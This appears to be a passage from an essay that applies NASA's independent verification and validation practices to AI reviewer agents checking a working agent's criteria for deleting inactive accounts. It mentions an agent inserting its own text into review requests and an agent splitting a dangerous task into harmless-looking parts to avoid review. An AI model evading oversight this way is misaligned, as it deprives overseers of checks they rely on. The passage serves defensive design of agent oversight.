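| 2 | Consistency | When an account reaches two years, one criterion requires deletion that day and another gives the customer 30 days |
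| 2 | Validity | A program that only hides accounts from the search would pass |
| 4 | Testability | "Noticeably" sets no measurable limit |
| 4 | Traceability | Nobody requested the warning email |

NASA recommends that each defect record include the dates, severity, affected component, type of defect, status and the reason for the decision. Its template for recording risks adds a useful field. NASA (2017) asks reviewers to state specific, measurable conditions for closing each risk. With that addition, the most serious finding might read:

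- Severity: 1.
- Type: missing criterion.
- Description: if the program can't read the legal-hold flags, the criteria allow it to delete accounts under hold.
- Evidence: the request excludes accounts under legal hold, and none of the seven criteria covers unreadable flags.
- Condition for closing: in a test that makes the flags unreadable, the program deletes nothing.
- Status: open.

The four findings at levels 1 and 2 go to a second reviewer agent, which tries to disprove them before anyone else reads them. This copies NASA's extra check on serious reports. Agent reviewers need this check too, because Sion and April's reviewers often objected to correct programs. The second agent would preferably run on a different capable model, since a copy of the first reviewer may accept the same false alarm.

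The reviewer does not rewrite the criteria. The Space Station's reviewers followed the same rule to avoid reviewing their own work. That reason is weaker for agents because a company, unlike NASA, can start a new reviewer after every correction at almost no cost. Keeping the roles separate still makes it easier to see who introduced an error.

### Questions for the person

Some findings can be fixed by rewording the criteria, so they go to the working agent. It can require the program to stop if it can't read the legal-hold flags, and test for deletion by checking the database instead of the search. It can also replace "noticeably" with the website's existing target that 95 percent of pages load within one second.

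Other findings depend on what the shop wants. The reviewer sends the manager three questions:

- Does a purchase count as activity, or only a login?
- The draft gives customers a warning and 30 days to keep their accounts. You did not request this. Do you want it?
- Both agents assumed that the legal-hold flag is complete and up to date. Is it?

The manager answers that both logins and purchases count and that the warning is a good idea. She doesn't know about the flag, so she asks the legal department. Its staff keep their own register of holds and update the flags once a month. If a court ordered a hold last week, the flag may not show it yet.

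The two agents could not have learned this from the request or the database. NASA also leaves this kind of judgment to the project manager, who is responsible for validating that the software will work as intended in the customer's environment.

NASA's reviewers may work with a project for years and can learn whom to ask. A reviewer agent may get only a few minutes with one person, who may guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Naming the department likely to have the answer helps, as does asking few questions, since people pay less attention to repeated requests. But a reviewer can still fail to ask the most important question, as Sion and April's reviewers did.

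### The second draft and what remained wrong

The working agent revises its criteria within minutes. In the new draft, the program checks the legal department's register when it sends the warning email, and deletes the account 30 days later. The reviewer repeats all its checks and finds a new error. If the legal department adds a hold during those 30 days, the program will delete the account anyway. The working agent moves the check to the moment before deletion, and the manager approves eight criteria:

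1. An account becomes inactive when its customer has neither logged in nor bought anything for two years.
2. On that day, the program emails the customer a warning.
3. The program deletes the account 30 days after the warning unless the customer has logged in or bought something since.
4. Immediately before each deletion, the program checks the legal department's register and keeps any account under hold.
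5. If the program can't read the register, it deletes nothing and alerts an operator.
6. After a deletion, a direct search of the database finds no record of the account.
7. While the program runs, 95 percent of pages load within one second.
8. After each run, the program logs the number of accounts it deleted.

If a customer last logged in on 1 March 2024 and has bought nothing since, the program sends the warning on 1 March 2026 and deletes the account on 31 March.

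| Fault | Who caught it | How |
|---|---|---|
| No rule for unreadable legal-hold flags | Reviewer | Its own list covered this failure |
| No definition of "inactive" | Reviewer, and the manager chose a meaning | Writing its own criteria |
| Immediate deletion and a 30-day wait | Reviewer | Consistency check |
| Hidden accounts count as deleted | Reviewer | Comparing the two lists |
| "Noticeably" has no limit | Reviewer | Testability check |
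| Unrequested warning email | Reviewer, and the manager decided to keep it | Traceability check |
| Legal-hold flags up to a month out of date | Legal department | Answering a question about a shared assumption |
| Hold added during the 30 days | Reviewer | Second review |
| Deletion of accounts with unspent store credit | Nobody | – |

The last fault appears in neither agent's list, and no question led the manager to think of it. The shop will probably discover it when customers complain that their money has gone. The models in Song's study were also poor at finding omissions.

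A correction can introduce a new error, as it did in Carl and Diane's case. *IVV 09-1* tells reviewers to consider whether new results affect analysis they have already finished. Agents have an advantage here because a full second review takes them little effort, but the working agent still has to wait for each review before it writes any code.

### A reviewer without an employer or a budget

NASA's reviewers work for a separate organization with its own budget, but a reviewer agent has neither by default. The working agent, or the software that runs it, often starts the reviewer and controls what it reads and when it stops.

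NASA sometimes allows a similar arrangement, in which a developer chooses and pays the company that reviews its software. According to *8.06*, NASA may then appoint a surveillance team to confirm that the review takes place and that the findings reach the right people. The team reads the reviewers' plan and reports and attends meetings, but usually doesn't repeat their technical work.

For agents, ordinary software outside both agents could do much of this. It would start the review, pass on the person's exact request, store the findings where neither agent can change them, and block coding until someone has closed all level 1 and 2 findings. Without such software, an agent could add its own text to the review requests, as the agent in charge did in Abdo and Brom's project. Someone not responsible for the deadline should set the reviewer's spending limit, for the same reason NASA keeps its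 reviewers' budget out of the developer's control.

NASA's *SWE-141* also bars reviewers from belonging to any company associated with the developer. Two agents running on the same company's model would not meet a strict reading of that rule. Using another company's model for the reviewer would come closer to meeting it, but Kim and colleagues found that this does not guarantee different mistakes.

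Unlike human reviewers, reviewer agents can also be copied. Reviewers of NASA's Orion spacecraft could not keep up with its developers and, "without the ability to clone ourselves", concentrated on the highest-risk software, according to SAIC's *Keeping Pace with Human Spaceflight*. A company can solve that shortage by running more copies of a reviewer agent, but a fault in the agent's instructions then affects every review, whereas a careless human reviewer affects only their own work.

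### When a small task should skip review

NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017) allows its IV&V program to accept a risk if the consequences would be tolerable, or if no reasonable action would reduce it further. The same reasoning applies to an agent's smaller tasks. Instead of using Page's threshold in staff-years, a company can compare the expected saving with the cost of review:

Review pays if p × d × L > R

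Here p is the chance that the criteria contain an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, d is the chance that the review leads someone to correct it, L is the average cost of such an error, and R is the cost of the review, including people's time.

Nobody has measured p or d for criteria that a working agent proposes. The example below assumes that one set of criteria in five contains such an error (p = 0.2) and that review corrects half of these errors (d = 0.5). A person's time costs $60 an hour, and the reviewer agent costs $1 for the two smaller tasks and $3 for the account deletion, which needs a second review.

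| Task | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected saving | Person's time for review | Total cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns in a weekly internal report | $15 | $1.50 | 5 minutes | $6 | Skip |
| Add discount codes to the shop | $600 | $60 | 15 minutes | $16 | Review |
| Delete inactive accounts | $6,000 | $600 | 45 minutes | $48 | Review |

A review that takes five minutes of a person's time breaks even if an error would cost $60, or an hour's work. If only one set of criteria in 20 contains an error, the break-even point rises to $240. Most of the cost of review is the person's time. An agent-only review would cost $1 and could be worthwhile even for the weekly report, if the working agent can correct the errors without help. Reviews of small tasks should therefore usually omit only the human part.

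An average cost is a poor guide when a rare mistake could be disastrous. The $6,000 covers restoring accounts and contacting customers, but not a penalty for destroying evidence. NASA avoids this problem by requiring IV&V for every human spaceflight project, regardless of cost. A company could require a full review whenever a task permanently deletes data, makes payments, changes who has access to a system, or contacts people outside the company. It could apply the formula to everything else.

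The working agent should not decide which rule applies, just as a NASA project manager can't waive IV&V on their own. The agent could also avoid review by splitting a dangerous task into parts that look harmless. For example, it could split the deletion of inactive accounts into a search, which changes nothing, and a function that deletes whatever accounts it receives, which may look like routine code. So the company should assess the original request as a whole.

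Someone should record the reason for each skipped review. NASA's auditors found such reasons missing in 2014. The company could also review a random sample of the skipped tasks in full. The errors in that sample would give a first estimate of p, and planting known errors in other criteria would give a first estimate of d.
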